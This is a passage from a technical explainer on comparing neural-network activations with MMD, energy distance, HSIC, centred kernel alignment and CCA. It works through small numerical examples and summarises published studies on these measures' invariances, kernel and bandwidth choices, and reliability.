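The Gaussian kernel does give a value above 0, as it does for any two different distributions. Kernels with this property are called characteristic, and they make MMD a metric. With other kernels, two different distributions can be at distance 0. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) gives a simple test for kernels that depend only on x − y. The Fourier transform breaks such a kernel down into waves of different frequencies. If the kernel is bounded and continuous, it is characteristic exactly when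 no range of frequencies is missing. This is because MMD² adds up the squared differences between the two distributions at each frequency, weighted by the strength of that frequency in the kernel, so a difference confined to frequencies that the kernel lacks would have no effect.

Rotating X has so little effect on the score because the Gaussian kernel contains every frequency but its high frequencies are very weak. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the kernel, some clearly different distributions have an MMD arbitrarily close to 0 because they differ only at high frequencies. Sampling noise can easily hide such a difference. If the four points of X are equally likely, two samples of about 900 rows from this distribution have an average biased estimate of 0.0008, the same as the true value for the rotated copy. A smaller bandwidth helps in this case, since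 σ = 0.5 raises the true value to 0.21.

A characteristic kernel guarantees only that the exact MMD is above 0 when two distributions differ. A small estimate from a few hundred texts is therefore weak evidence that the two sets of activations come from the same distribution, especially if the difference that matters is subtle.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues also explain why MMD is attractive for data with many dimensions. Estimates of the earth mover's distance converge to the true value more slowly as the number of dimensions grows. With a bounded kernel that depends only on x − y, the MMD estimate converges at a rate that does not depend on the number of dimensions. Some differences can still be harder to detect than others in a wide layer, because the true MMD may itself be tiny.

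### Energy distance

Energy distance has the same three terms as MMD but uses distances instead of kernel values, so the signs are reversed:

energy distance = 2E ‖x − y‖ − E ‖x − x′‖ − E ‖y − y′‖

*Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) gives a general form of this expression, which is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are equal. It is a squared MMD, up to a factor of 2, for the kernel ½(‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖).

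The energy distance between X and 3X is 6.16 − 1.21 − 3.62 = 1.33. The distances must not be squared, because the formula would then reduce to twice the squared distance between the centroids, which is 0 for X and 3X. Energy distance has no bandwidth to choose, which is convenient, but researchers therefore cannot adjust it to look for finer differences.

### MMD on the activations of language models

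MMD can compare two versions of the same model if their neurons still correspond. In *Hopscotch*, Eyceoz, Nayak and colleagues (2025) removed some of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attention blocks, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens. To compensate, they learned scaling factors for the outputs of the remaining parts, without changing the model's weights. They then measured the MMD between the hidden states (the activations passed from layer to layer) of the original and shortened models.

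Scaling reduced the MMD at all seven reported layers. It fell from 0.26 to 0.11 at layer 19 and from 0.62 to 0.40 at layer 28, but only from 0.35 to 0.34 at layer 4. This is evidence that scaling brings the overall distribution of activations closer to the original, but not that each text has regained its original activations, because MMD ignores which activations came from which text.

*MMD-Flagger* (Mitsuzawa and Garreau, 2025) uses MMD to detect hallucinations in machine translation, which are fluent translations whose meaning departs from the source text. It compares a model's default translation with alternatives sampled at different temperatures, where a higher temperature makes the choice of each token more random. The default translation comes from beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations at each step and looks for the most probable complete one.

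Mitsuzawa and Garreau expected low-temperature samples to be almost identical to the default when the model translates correctly. As the temperature rises, the samples should move steadily away from the default. When the model hallucinates, several continuations may be about equally likely, so even low-temperature samples differ from the default. The distance from the default may then fall before it rises, producing a U-shaped curve.

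For each source sentence, they drew 25 translations at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. They turned every translation into a vector and computed the MMD between the default translation and the 25 samples at each temperature. The default translation comes from beam search, which always gives the same output, so one of the two distributions is a single point. If the MMD was lowest at temperature 0.1, they accepted the default translation. Otherwise, they flagged it as a hallucination.

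The main version of MMD-Flagger uses each output token's vector from the model's word-embedding table, rather than hidden states, and averages these vectors or joins them end to end. On 3,413 German-to-English translations, of which about 9% were hallucinations, the best variant found 85% of the hallucinations. A simpler baseline that flags translations the model assigns a low probability found the same share with fewer false alarms, as 19% of its flags were correct, compared with 13% for MMD-Flagger.

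The second dataset covered 18 language pairs, and about 26% of its translations were hallucinations. MMD-Flagger found about 82% of them, while the best competing method found 55%. However, MMD-Flagger flagged roughly 74% of all translations. Flagging that many at random would have found about 74% of the hallucinations, so the improvement over chance is small.

Mitsuzawa and Garreau also tried the hidden states of each decoder layer, the part of the network that writes the translation. This raised the share of hallucinations found to as much as 92% on the German-to-English data and 91% on the other dataset. But only 10% and 26% of the flags, respectively, were correct, hardly better than the proportion of hallucinations in the data. The layer that detected the most hallucinations also varied; it was the first layer in one model and the last in the other. The hidden states therefore provide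 little evidence that this use of MMD can separate hallucinations from correct translations.

The choice of kernel made little difference to the main version. On the German-to-English data, with the token vectors joined end to end, the method detected 83% of the hallucinations with the linear kernel and 85% with the Gaussian kernel. With the linear kernel, the method measures the Euclidean distance from the default translation's vector to the average of the samples' vectors, so this distance alone accounted for nearly all of the method's performance.

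## Centred kernel alignment between representations

MMD can only compare activations that share the same columns, and those of two separately trained networks do not. Their Gram matrices on the same n inputs can still be compared entry by entry, and centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar the two matrices are.

The idea behind centred kernel alignment (CKA) predates its use on neural networks. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, trace it to a 2001 paper by Cristianini and colleagues, who compared Gram matrices without centring them. Cortes and colleagues showed in 2012 how much centring matters in practice. With the linear kernel, CKA equals the RV coefficient, which statisticians have used since 1976.

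### From Gram matrices to HSIC

Let K be the Gram matrix of the first network and L that of the second. The simplest way to compare them is to multiply matching entries and add up the results:

⟨K, L⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ

This is the inner product of the two tables, with each table read as a vector of n² numbers. It is large when pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other.

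Without centring, the sum can be large for an uninteresting reason. Gaussian kernel values are always positive, so any two Gaussian Gram matrices have a positive inner product, even if the networks have nothing in common. Replacing K with HKH and L with HLH removes this common offset. The inner product of the centred tables, divided by (n−1)², is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

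HSIC(K, L) = Tr(KHLH) / (n−1)²

HSIC still depends on the scale of the activations. For X compared with itself, the inner product is 8 and HSIC is 8/9, or about 0.89. For X and 3X, every entry of the second table is nine times as large, so HSIC rises to 8. CKA removes this effect by dividing by the values that each network gives when compared with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

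Comparing 3X with itself gives an HSIC of 72, so the CKA between X and 3X is 8/√(0.89 × 72) = 8/8 = 1.

*SOTAlign* (2026) shows that CKA is exactly the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, treated as vectors. Rescaling the activations changes the length of these vectors but not their direction, so CKA stays the same. CKA cannot be negative because centred Gram matrices have no negative eigenvalues.

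CKA is strictly between 0 and 1 when X is compared with a second network whose single neuron outputs 1, −1, 0 and 0 on the four inputs. This network separates the first two inputs just as X does, but gives the same output for the last two. The inner product of the tables is 4 and their lengths are √8 and 2, so CKA is 4/(2.83 × 2) = 0.71.

### The linear formula

With the linear kernel and centred columns, CKA becomes

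CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. To see why, write K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Their inner product is Tr(XXᵀYYᵀ). A trace stays the same when the last factor moves to the front, so

Tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = Tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖²

Setting Y equal to X gives ‖XXᵀ‖ = ‖XᵀX‖, which accounts for the denominator. The factors of (n−1)² cancel.

The left side of this identity adds up products over all pairs of inputs, while the right side adds up squares over all pairs of neurons. Each entry of YᵀX is the inner product of one neuron in the second network with one neuron in the first, which is n−1 times their covariance. Comparing two tables of similarities between inputs therefore gives the same number, up to a constant factor, as squaring the covariance of every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other and adding up the squares. Because the sum covers every pair, neurons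 don't have to be matched across the networks. For X and 3X, both diagonal entries of YᵀX are 6, so the numerator is 72. The denominator is also 2.83 × 25.46 = 72.

The linear formula also saves memory. For 50,000 tokens and 4,096 neurons, a Gram matrix has 2.5 billion entries, but XᵀX has about 17 million. *Convergence Without Understanding* uses this formula as its main measure for the 91 pairs of its 14 language models. It also reports how much each input's five nearest neighbours overlap between models.

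CKA and the Procrustes distance both depend on YᵀX. Williams and colleagues point out that Procrustes uses the sum of this matrix's singular values, while CKA uses the sum of their squares. CKA therefore gives more weight to the few directions in which the two networks covary most.

### HSIC as a maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton and colleagues introduced HSIC in 2005 to test whether two variables are independent. Kornblith and colleagues note that HSIC is equivalent to an MMD between two distributions of pairs.

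A sample from the joint distribution is a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) of activations that the two networks produce for the same randomly drawn input. A sample from the product of the marginals is a pair (xᵢ, yⱼ) in which the two networks' inputs are drawn independently. Each network's activations have the same distribution in both cases, and only the pairing differs. If the two networks' activations were independent, the two distributions of pairs would be identical.

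A kernel for pairs can be the product k(x, x′) · l(y, y′), where k is the kernel for the first network and l is the kernel for the second. Putting this into the three-term formula for MMD² gives

MMD² = mean(Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ) + mean(K) · mean(L) − 2 · meanᵢ(K̄ᵢ L̄ᵢ) = Tr(KHLH) / n²

where K̄ᵢ and L̄ᵢ are the averages of row i in each table. This is HSIC with n² in place of (n−1)², a difference that cancels in CKA.

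For X and 3X, the joint distribution has four equally likely pairs, such as (1,0) with (3,0), while the product of the marginals has all 16 combinations. Every row of the linear Gram matrices averages 0, so only the first term of MMD² is nonzero, and MMD² = 72/16 = 4.5.

CKA measures dependence between paired representations, whereas MMD measures distance between datasets. The CKA between X and 3X is 1 because each row of X determines its partner in 3X, but their MMD with the Gaussian kernel was 0.791 because the two sets of points lie in different places. If we randomly shuffle the rows of a very large activation matrix, its distribution stays the same, so the MMD between the original and the shuffled copy is 0. Their CKA is also close to 0, because the paired rows no longer give information about each other.

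The kernel determines which kinds of dependence CKA can detect. Suppose one neuron outputs −1, 1, 0 and 0 for four inputs, and a neuron in another network outputs the absolute values 1, 1, 0 and 0. The second output depends entirely on the first, but their covariance is 0, so linear CKA is 0. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 1, which is the median distance between outputs for each neuron, CKA is 0.38. Kornblith and colleagues say that, for sufficiently rich kernels, HSIC is 0 only when the variables are independent, although its size is not an estimate of mutual information (the amount that one variable reveals about another). They consider mutual information unsuitable for comparing layers because, if every layer of a network is invertible, no layer loses any information about the input, and every pair of layers gets the same value.

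### Why CKA ignores rotation but not stretching

Rotating one network's activations replaces X with XQ, where Q is orthogonal. Linear CKA stays the same because the Gram matrix does not change: (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Multiplying only the first neuron of X by 3 gives a matrix with rows (3,0), (−3,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). Its CKA with X is 40/(2.83 × 18.11) = 0.78, compared with 1 before the scaling.

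The next layer's weights can undo this stretch, but Kornblith and colleagues object to similarity measures that ignore every invertible linear map. Their theorem about layers with at least as many neurons as there are examples has a short proof. Let X and Y be any two n by d activation matrices with d at least n and linearly independent rows. We can add d − n rows to each matrix to make invertible square matrices X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y. A measure that ignores invertible linear maps must therefore treat X and Y as the same representation.

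A network with two neurons might give two inputs the activations (1,0) and (0,1), which are clearly different, while another gives them (1,0) and (1,0.01), which are nearly identical. An invertible linear map turns the first pair into the second, so a measure that is invariant to such maps cannot distinguish the two representations.

Kornblith and colleagues' other objection to measures that ignore stretching is that stretching affects training. In a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes how the model learns, while rotating them does not. They also found that networks trained from different starting weights had similar largest principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance in the activations. A measure that ignores stretching gives two networks that agree only in these components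 the same score as two that agree only in components with very little variance.

A similarity measure that is invariant to both rotations and the rescaling of individual neurons is invariant to all invertible linear maps, because the singular value decomposition factors any such map into a rotation, a separate rescaling of each axis and another rotation (counting reflections as rotations).

However, this choice makes CKA sensitive to duplicated features. Suppose a network contains an exact duplicate of the first neuron in X. The duplicate adds no information, and the next layer could halve both weights and compute the same result. But the duplicate doubles the first neuron's contribution to the Gram matrix, so CKA with X falls to 0.95. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that scaling or duplicating features changes their weight in linear CKA, so two networks can be exactly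 aligned in a weaker sense and still score below 1. A score below 1 is therefore not evidence that either network lacks information that the other has.

### Canonical correlation analysis as the rival

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Morcos and colleagues used to compare generalising and memorising networks, ignores every invertible linear map in its basic form. Kornblith and colleagues show that it differs from linear CKA only in how it weights directions. Let uᵢ be the eigenvectors of the centred Gram matrix XXᵀ and λᵢ their eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a pattern of n numbers across the inputs, and its eigenvalue gives the amount of variation in the activations that follows this pattern. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for YYᵀ. Then

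CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

mean squared CCA correlation = Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / d₁

where d₁ is the width of the narrower layer. For X and its stretched copy, both networks have the same two patterns, one that separates the first two inputs and one that separates the last two. The eigenvalues are 2 and 2 for X but 18 and 2 for the copy. CCA counts two perfect matches and gives 1, while CKA takes the eigenvalues into account and gives 0.78.

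CCA gives a pattern that accounts for a thousandth of the variation as much weight as the main one, even if the smaller pattern is mostly noise. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that CCA is sensitive to small perturbations when a matrix is ill-conditioned, meaning that its largest and smallest singular values differ greatly. Researchers have proposed two fixes: singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which discards the smallest components before running CCA, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), the weighted version that Morcos and colleagues used.

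### Matching layers between networks

Kornblith and colleagues compared the measures on pairs of networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. The layer most similar to layer 5 of one network should be layer 5 of the other. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each measure picked the corresponding layer, excluding the output layer. Random guessing among the remaining nine layers would succeed about 11% of the time.

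They repeated the test with ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers that alternate between attention and feed-forward. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. They took the transformer activations either directly after the attention or feed-forward operation or after its output was added to the residual stream. The number next to Gaussian CKA is the bandwidth as a fraction of the median distance.

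| Measure | Image network | Transformer, after attention or feed-forward | Transformer, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
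| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Gaussian CKA, 0.2 | 80.6 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| Gaussian CKA, 0.4 | 99.1 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| Gaussian CKA, 0.8 | 99.3 | 93.6 | 90.0 |

On the image network, CKA did far better than the other measures, and most versions of CCA did no better than chance. Linear HSIC has the same numerator as linear CKA, so the difference between its 22.2% and linear CKA's 99.3% comes entirely from normalisation. Without normalisation, a layer with large activations can get the highest similarity score whatever layer it is compared with.

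The transformer results are much less one-sided. Every measure did better than chance, and linear CKA scored lower than CCA at both locations in the table. The choice of kernel also mattered in the residual stream, where Gaussian CKA with a bandwidth of 0.4 matched 98.1% of sublayers and linear CKA matched 73.6%. The case for CKA over CCA therefore depends on the architecture, and the most striking numbers come from one small image network.

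The test also checks only whether a measure ranks layers correctly, not what a particular value, such as 0.8, means. In another experiment, Kornblith and colleagues compared CKA with the accuracy of probes trained on each layer. They made a network deeper by repeating its layers. Doubling the depth raised the network's accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%, but an eightfold increase lowered it to 91.3%. In the deepest network, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Probe accuracy was consistent with this, as it stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

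*Unraveling Syntax* points out that CKA does not identify what two layers have in common. To find what was shared, Kornblith and colleagues applied one network's Gram matrix to the eigenvectors of the other's. In the 64-unit layer before the output, the networks shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, which matches the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

### Two datasets without matching rows

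If the rows of two datasets are not paired, their CKA score depends on the order in which the rows are stored. Swapping the second and third rows of X gives a matrix with the same data, but its CKA with X is 0.5. Of the 24 possible orders of the four rows, 8 give a CKA of 1 and the other 16 give 0.5.

Vance and Flynn (2024), in *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity*, tried CKA across datasets in practice. They used networks that estimate a person's heart rate from video and trained them on 21 sets of recordings. They wanted a score that would predict a network's error on recordings from a different set, and tested three ways of using CKA:

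- One network on two datasets, comparing each layer's activations on the first with its activations on the second. The average correlation with the error was only −0.125.
- Two networks on one dataset, where one had trained on that dataset and the other had not. The correlation was −0.896, so networks with more similar activations made smaller errors.
- One network on each dataset separately, using CKA to compare its layers with one another, and then taking the average difference between the two resulting tables. The correlation was 0.781, so a larger difference went with larger errors.

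Only the version without matching rows failed. Vance and Flynn explain that the features were poorly correlated between datasets, for example because the pulses in two unrelated videos are out of phase. Comparing two networks on one dataset worked best, but it requires a network already trained on the target data. Taking the difference between layer tables doesn't require such a network, but it failed for networks trained on one unusual dataset, in which the experimenters had projected pulsating light onto people's faces.

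Even with correctly paired rows, a CKA value describes two networks only on the inputs used to compute it. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) points out that the similarity between two image models can vary from one dataset to another, and therefore measures how well the similarities between many pairs of models on one dataset correlate with those on another.

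For two datasets in the same model, a possible substitute for CKA is second-moment alignment, which Sweeney computes from uncentred activations. The second-moment matrix of a dataset, which holds the average product of every pair of neurons' activations, is

M = (1/n) XᵀX

The alignment of datasets A and B is the cosine between their matrices:

second-moment alignment = ⟨M_A, M_B⟩ / (‖M_A‖ ‖M_B‖)

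The size of M depends only on the number of neurons, so the datasets can have different numbers of rows. Reordering the rows of X does not change M, so the alignment between X and the reordered copy is 1.

CKA can be 1 when second-moment alignment is 0. Suppose that four texts in one dataset produce the activations (1,0), (−1,0), (2,0) and (−2,0), while four texts in another produce (0,1), (0,−1), (0,2) and (0,−2). The first dataset activates only one neuron and the second only the other, so their second-moment alignment is 0. But if the rows are paired in this order, their CKA is 1, because CKA ignores rotations and the second set of activations is a rotation of the first. Ignoring rotations is appropriate when comparing two networks, but when comparing two datasets in the same network, it hides the fact that they activate different neurons.

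Sweeney shows that M represents the kernel mean embedding of a dataset under the kernel (x·y)². MMD with this kernel is the distance between two datasets' embeddings, while second-moment alignment is the cosine between them. For X and 3X, the squared MMD is 32 but the alignment is 1, because M for 3X is nine times M for X. The alignment is also 1 between X and its copy rotated by 45 degrees, because their second moments are the same. The alignment can therefore be 1 even when datasets differ in overall scale or in anything beyond second moments. Because nothing is centred, M depends on both a dataset's average activation and the variation around that average.

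### Variants of CKA

Researchers use the name CKA for several different calculations. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, needed 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA in code from five published projects. The versions differ in their kernel, in how they estimate HSIC and in whether they return the cosine or the angle. Williams and colleagues introduced the angle, the arccosine of CKA, because it satisfies the triangle inequality.

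Cloos and colleagues describe three estimators of HSIC. The standard one uses every entry of the centred Gram matrices, including the diagonal, where each input meets itself. An estimator that Lange and colleagues proposed in 2022 centres the matrices and then leaves out the diagonal. The unbiased estimator, which Song and colleagues published in 2007, sets the diagonal to 0 first and then corrects for the row and overall averages:

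HSIC = [ Tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n−1)(n−2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n−2) ] / (n(n−3))

where K̃ and L̃ are the Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) is about the resulting debiased CKA, which matters most when the inputs are few and the layers wide.

The table gives the CKA between X and the copy with its second and third rows exchanged, using each estimator with two kernels.

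| HSIC estimator | Linear kernel | Gaussian kernel (σ = 1.41) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Lange and colleagues | 0 | 0.29 |
| Unbiased | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With only four rows, the diagonal makes up a quarter of each table, so the scores differ far more than they would with thousands of inputs. Even so, one pair of matrices can score anywhere from −0.50 to 0.72 on measures that are all called centred kernel alignment. The unbiased version can be negative, so the usual range of 0 to 1 does not apply to it. Reported as angles, the three linear values would be 60, 90 and 120 degrees.

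Cloos and colleagues found that scores for the same pair of datasets also varied widely between versions on larger matrices. They generated random datasets of 40 examples and 20 features, then added increasing amounts of noise to produce 100 pairs ranging from identical to very different. An angle is easy to convert back into a cosine, but they found no general rule for converting between versions with different kernels or estimators. Two versions could even rank the pairs differently by similarity.

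Other variants of CKA restrict which inputs are compared with each other. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists a class-conditional form. Kornblith and colleagues tried a comparison of this kind on CIFAR-10 by computing CKA separately for the images of each class and averaging the results. The scores were similar to those for all images together, so the similarity between their networks did not come only from both separating the ten classes. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) describes CKNNA, which compares only inputs that are nearest neighbours in both networks. It therefore reflects local structure, whereas the largest distances between groups of inputs can dominate ordinary CKA.

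## How rescaling, rotation, shifts and outliers change each score

The table compares the running example X with six altered copies. The first two columns of numbers give the Euclidean distances between centroids and between matching rows. MMD² is the biased estimate with the kernel exp(−d²/4) (bandwidth √2), and CKA uses the linear kernel.

| Copy compared with X | Centroid distance | Frobenius distance | MMD² | CKA |
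|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every activation tripled | 0 | 4 | 0.626 | 1 |
| Only the first neuron tripled | 0 | 2.83 | 0.199 | 0.78 |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 0 | 2.83 | 0 | 1 |
| Shifted by (5,0) | 5 | 10 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Rows 1 and 3 swapped | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Row 1 moved to (10,0) | 2.25 | 9 | 0.125 | 0.55 |

Tripling every activation changes only the spread of the points, which affects the Frobenius distance and MMD but not the centroid distance or CKA. Tripling only the first neuron's activations stretches the square into a long diamond, which lowers CKA.

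The shift changes every measure except CKA, which centres the activations first. Swapping two rows does not change the set of points, so the centroid distance and MMD stay at 0, while the two paired measures change. Moving a single row to (10,0) changes all four values. It adds only 0.125 to MMD², and moving the row further would add no more, because a Gaussian kernel value cannot fall below 0. With n rows in each dataset, moving one row of an exact copy can raise MMD² to at most 2/n², but it can raise the two Euclidean distances without limit.

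The rotated copy has an MMD of 0 only because a quarter turn maps the corners of this square onto one another. Rotating the shifted copy by a quarter turn about the origin would move its centroid from (5,0) to (0,5), a distance of 7.07. Applying the same rotation to both datasets doesn't change the centroid distance or the Gaussian MMD, since these depend only on distances between points.

Rotating one network's activations doesn't change CKA, but it may change what the rest of the network computes. Many networks apply ReLU, which sets negative values to 0, to each neuron separately. X and a copy rotated by 45 degrees have a CKA of 1, but after ReLU their CKA is 0.63. *Contravariance Theory* builds on this effect to prove that if two networks match up to a linear map in two adjacent layers, the neurons whose nonlinearity affects the task must match one to one, apart from rescaling, so the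 axes in such layers are not arbitrary.

### Scale and the choice of bandwidth

Euclidean distance grows in proportion to the activations, so raw distances from layers with different norms are not comparable. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activation vectors by 1 unit in an early layer, where their typical length is 10, and by 5 units in a late layer, where it is 200. The raw distance is five times larger in the late layer, but the relative change is 2.5%, compared with 10% in the early layer.

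The Gaussian MMD depends on distances relative to the bandwidth σ, so making all activations ten times larger has the same effect as making σ ten times smaller. For X and 3X, MMD² is 0.626 at σ = 1.41. At σ = 0.14 it is 0.5, the value for any two sets of four well-separated points, because each row then resembles only itself. At σ = 14.1 it is 0.0008. When σ is much larger than all the distances, the kernel is approximately 1 − d²/(2σ²), which gives

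MMD² ≈ (centroid distance)² / σ²

A bandwidth that is far too large therefore reduces MMD to the distance between centroids divided by a large number. X and 3X have the same centroid, so their MMD² falls even faster as the bandwidth σ grows, in proportion to 1/σ⁴.

The usual remedy is the median rule, which sets σ to the median distance between points. For an unpaired comparison, the researcher can calculate this median from the pooled rows of both datasets. The pooled median for X and 3X is 3.16, which gives an MMD² of 0.161. For 10X and 30X, the median is ten times larger and MMD² is again 0.161.

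However, the median rule can rank candidates in the wrong order when a researcher compares several of them with one target. With the pooled median, a copy of X shifted by 5 has an MMD² of 0.94, while a copy shifted by 50 has 0.81. The more distant dataset looks more similar because its distance also raises the bandwidth. Using one bandwidth for all candidates, such as the median distance within the target, avoids this reversal. At σ = 1.41 the values are 1.27 and 1.29, which are in the right order but almost equal, because the Gaussian kernel is close to zero at all distances much larger than σ.

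Gaussian CKA compares the pattern of similarities within one network with the pattern within the other, so each network needs its own bandwidth, as in the experiments by Kornblith and colleagues. With σ fixed at 1.41 for both, the Gaussian CKA between X and 3X is 0.91 instead of 1.

### Uneven stretching

If the first neuron of X is multiplied by a, the linear CKA between X and the stretched copy is

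CKA = (a² + 1) / √(2(a⁴ + 1))

Stretching by 10% gives a CKA of 0.996, tripling gives 0.78, and the value approaches 0.71 as the stretch factor a grows. *POUR* (2025), which presents a method for making a network forget learned information, proves that mild uneven stretching changes CKA only slightly, and uses this to justify measuring the method's results with CKA.

The lower limit of 0.71 applies only to two equally active neurons. With d uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, stretching one of them without limit brings CKA down towards 1/√d. For 100 neurons the limit is 0.1, even though the other 99 have not changed.

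### Moving some of the points

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copied an activation matrix and moved some of its rows by a distance c in one direction. This movement does not change the next layer's output if that layer's weight vectors are all orthogonal to the direction. For instance, a classifier with ten outputs has only ten weight vectors, so points in a 64-neuron layer can move in at least 54 independent directions without changing its output.

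Davari and colleagues proved that, as c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √(participation ratio)

Here the original matrix is centred, ρ is the share of rows that move, and m is their average position in the original matrix. The formula gives the same value if ρ and m instead describe the rows that stay. The participation ratio measures the effective number of dimensions. It is the square of the sum of the covariance eigenvalues, divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. It equals d when d directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and it approaches 1 when one direction has nearly all the variance.

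CKA approaches a limit because the gap between the two groups eventually becomes much larger than every other distance in the copy. The copy's Gram matrix then depends almost entirely on which group each input belongs to, and CKA measures how well this division matches the similarities in the original. When row 1 of X moves, ρ is 1/4, both squared lengths are 1 and the participation ratio is 2, so the limit is 1/3 × √2 = 0.47. At (10,0), CKA has already fallen to 0.55.

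For a realistic 10,000 rows and a participation ratio of 25, moving one row of typical length changes CKA by at most 5/9,999, or 0.0005. A single outlier can have a much larger effect, but only if it moves a long way. If it moves in a direction that the layer otherwise doesn't use, it must travel about 45 times the typical length before CKA falls to 0.71. If 100 rows (1%) move together, 4.5 typical lengths are enough to cause the same fall. A small group of unusual inputs is therefore more likely to lower CKA this much than one extreme input.

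Davari and colleagues expect the limit to be small in practice, partly because weight decay, a penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. The weight decay argument is weak because shrinking all activations reduces ‖m‖² and the mean of ‖x‖² by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The limit is also not always close to 0. If ten equally large classes form tight clusters at equal distances from one another, moving one whole class gives a limit of 1/9 × 1 × √9 ≈ 0.33.

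One test used two clouds of 10,000 points each, drawn from 1,000-dimensional cubes with sides of length 1 and centres 1.1 apart. Shifting every point in one cloud by the same amount preserves the distances within each cloud, but linear CKA between the original and shifted data fell below 0.2. The limit given by the formula is about 0.11. Gaussian CKA also fell when the bandwidth was the median distance or half of it.

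With a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, Gaussian CKA did not change, because the Gram matrix is nearly the identity matrix however the points are arranged. Almost all pairs of points in a 1,000-dimensional cube are about equally far apart, and at this bandwidth two points at the median distance have a kernel value of about 0.000004. The unchanged score is therefore not evidence of robustness. Small bandwidths also make scores less stable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* reports that scores varied slightly more between samples of 30,000 images with this bandwidth than between samples of 10,000 with the linear kernel.

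Davari and colleagues repeated the test on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using the activations of 10,000 training images in the last layer before the output. They moved the activations of one class at a time in a direction that did not cross the boundaries of a linear classifier. CKA quickly fell to nearly 0, although the same classifier labelled more than 90% of the images correctly both before and after the move. Moving a single image also brought CKA close to 0, but the image had to move much farther.

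### Rewriting a CKA map

A CKA map is a table of CKA values between all pairs of layers in a network. Researchers use these maps to infer how networks organise their computation. Davari and colleagues asked whether they could change a trained network's map without changing the network's behaviour. They trained the network further with a loss that penalised differences from a chosen target map and from the network's original outputs.

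| Target for the CKA map | Accuracy with linear CKA (%) | Accuracy with Gaussian CKA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| All layers as different as possible | 85.4 | 84.3 |

They produced maps that looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, using networks with accuracies of at least 85.3%. In another experiment, they made networks two, four and five times the normal width produce the map of a normal-width network. Accuracy changed from 93.9% to 93.3% at twice the width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times.

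In the network with similar layers throughout, a group of points from one class had moved far away from all the others in the last hidden layer. The loss did not specify how the activations should change, so this is good evidence that moving a subset of points is an easy way to alter CKA. Similar accuracy does not prove that the network works in the same way as before, because further training changed its weights and it may now reach many of its answers differently.

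High CKA can be misleading too. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA between their early layers was high, but the filters looked very different, and probes showed that the features were not equally useful for classification.

These experiments show what can happen to CKA but don't measure how often it happens in ordinary training. Davari and colleagues say that some of the problematic changes may not arise in many applications. They advise particular caution with models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as those downloaded from public collections, and recommend using several measures, including the Procrustes distance.

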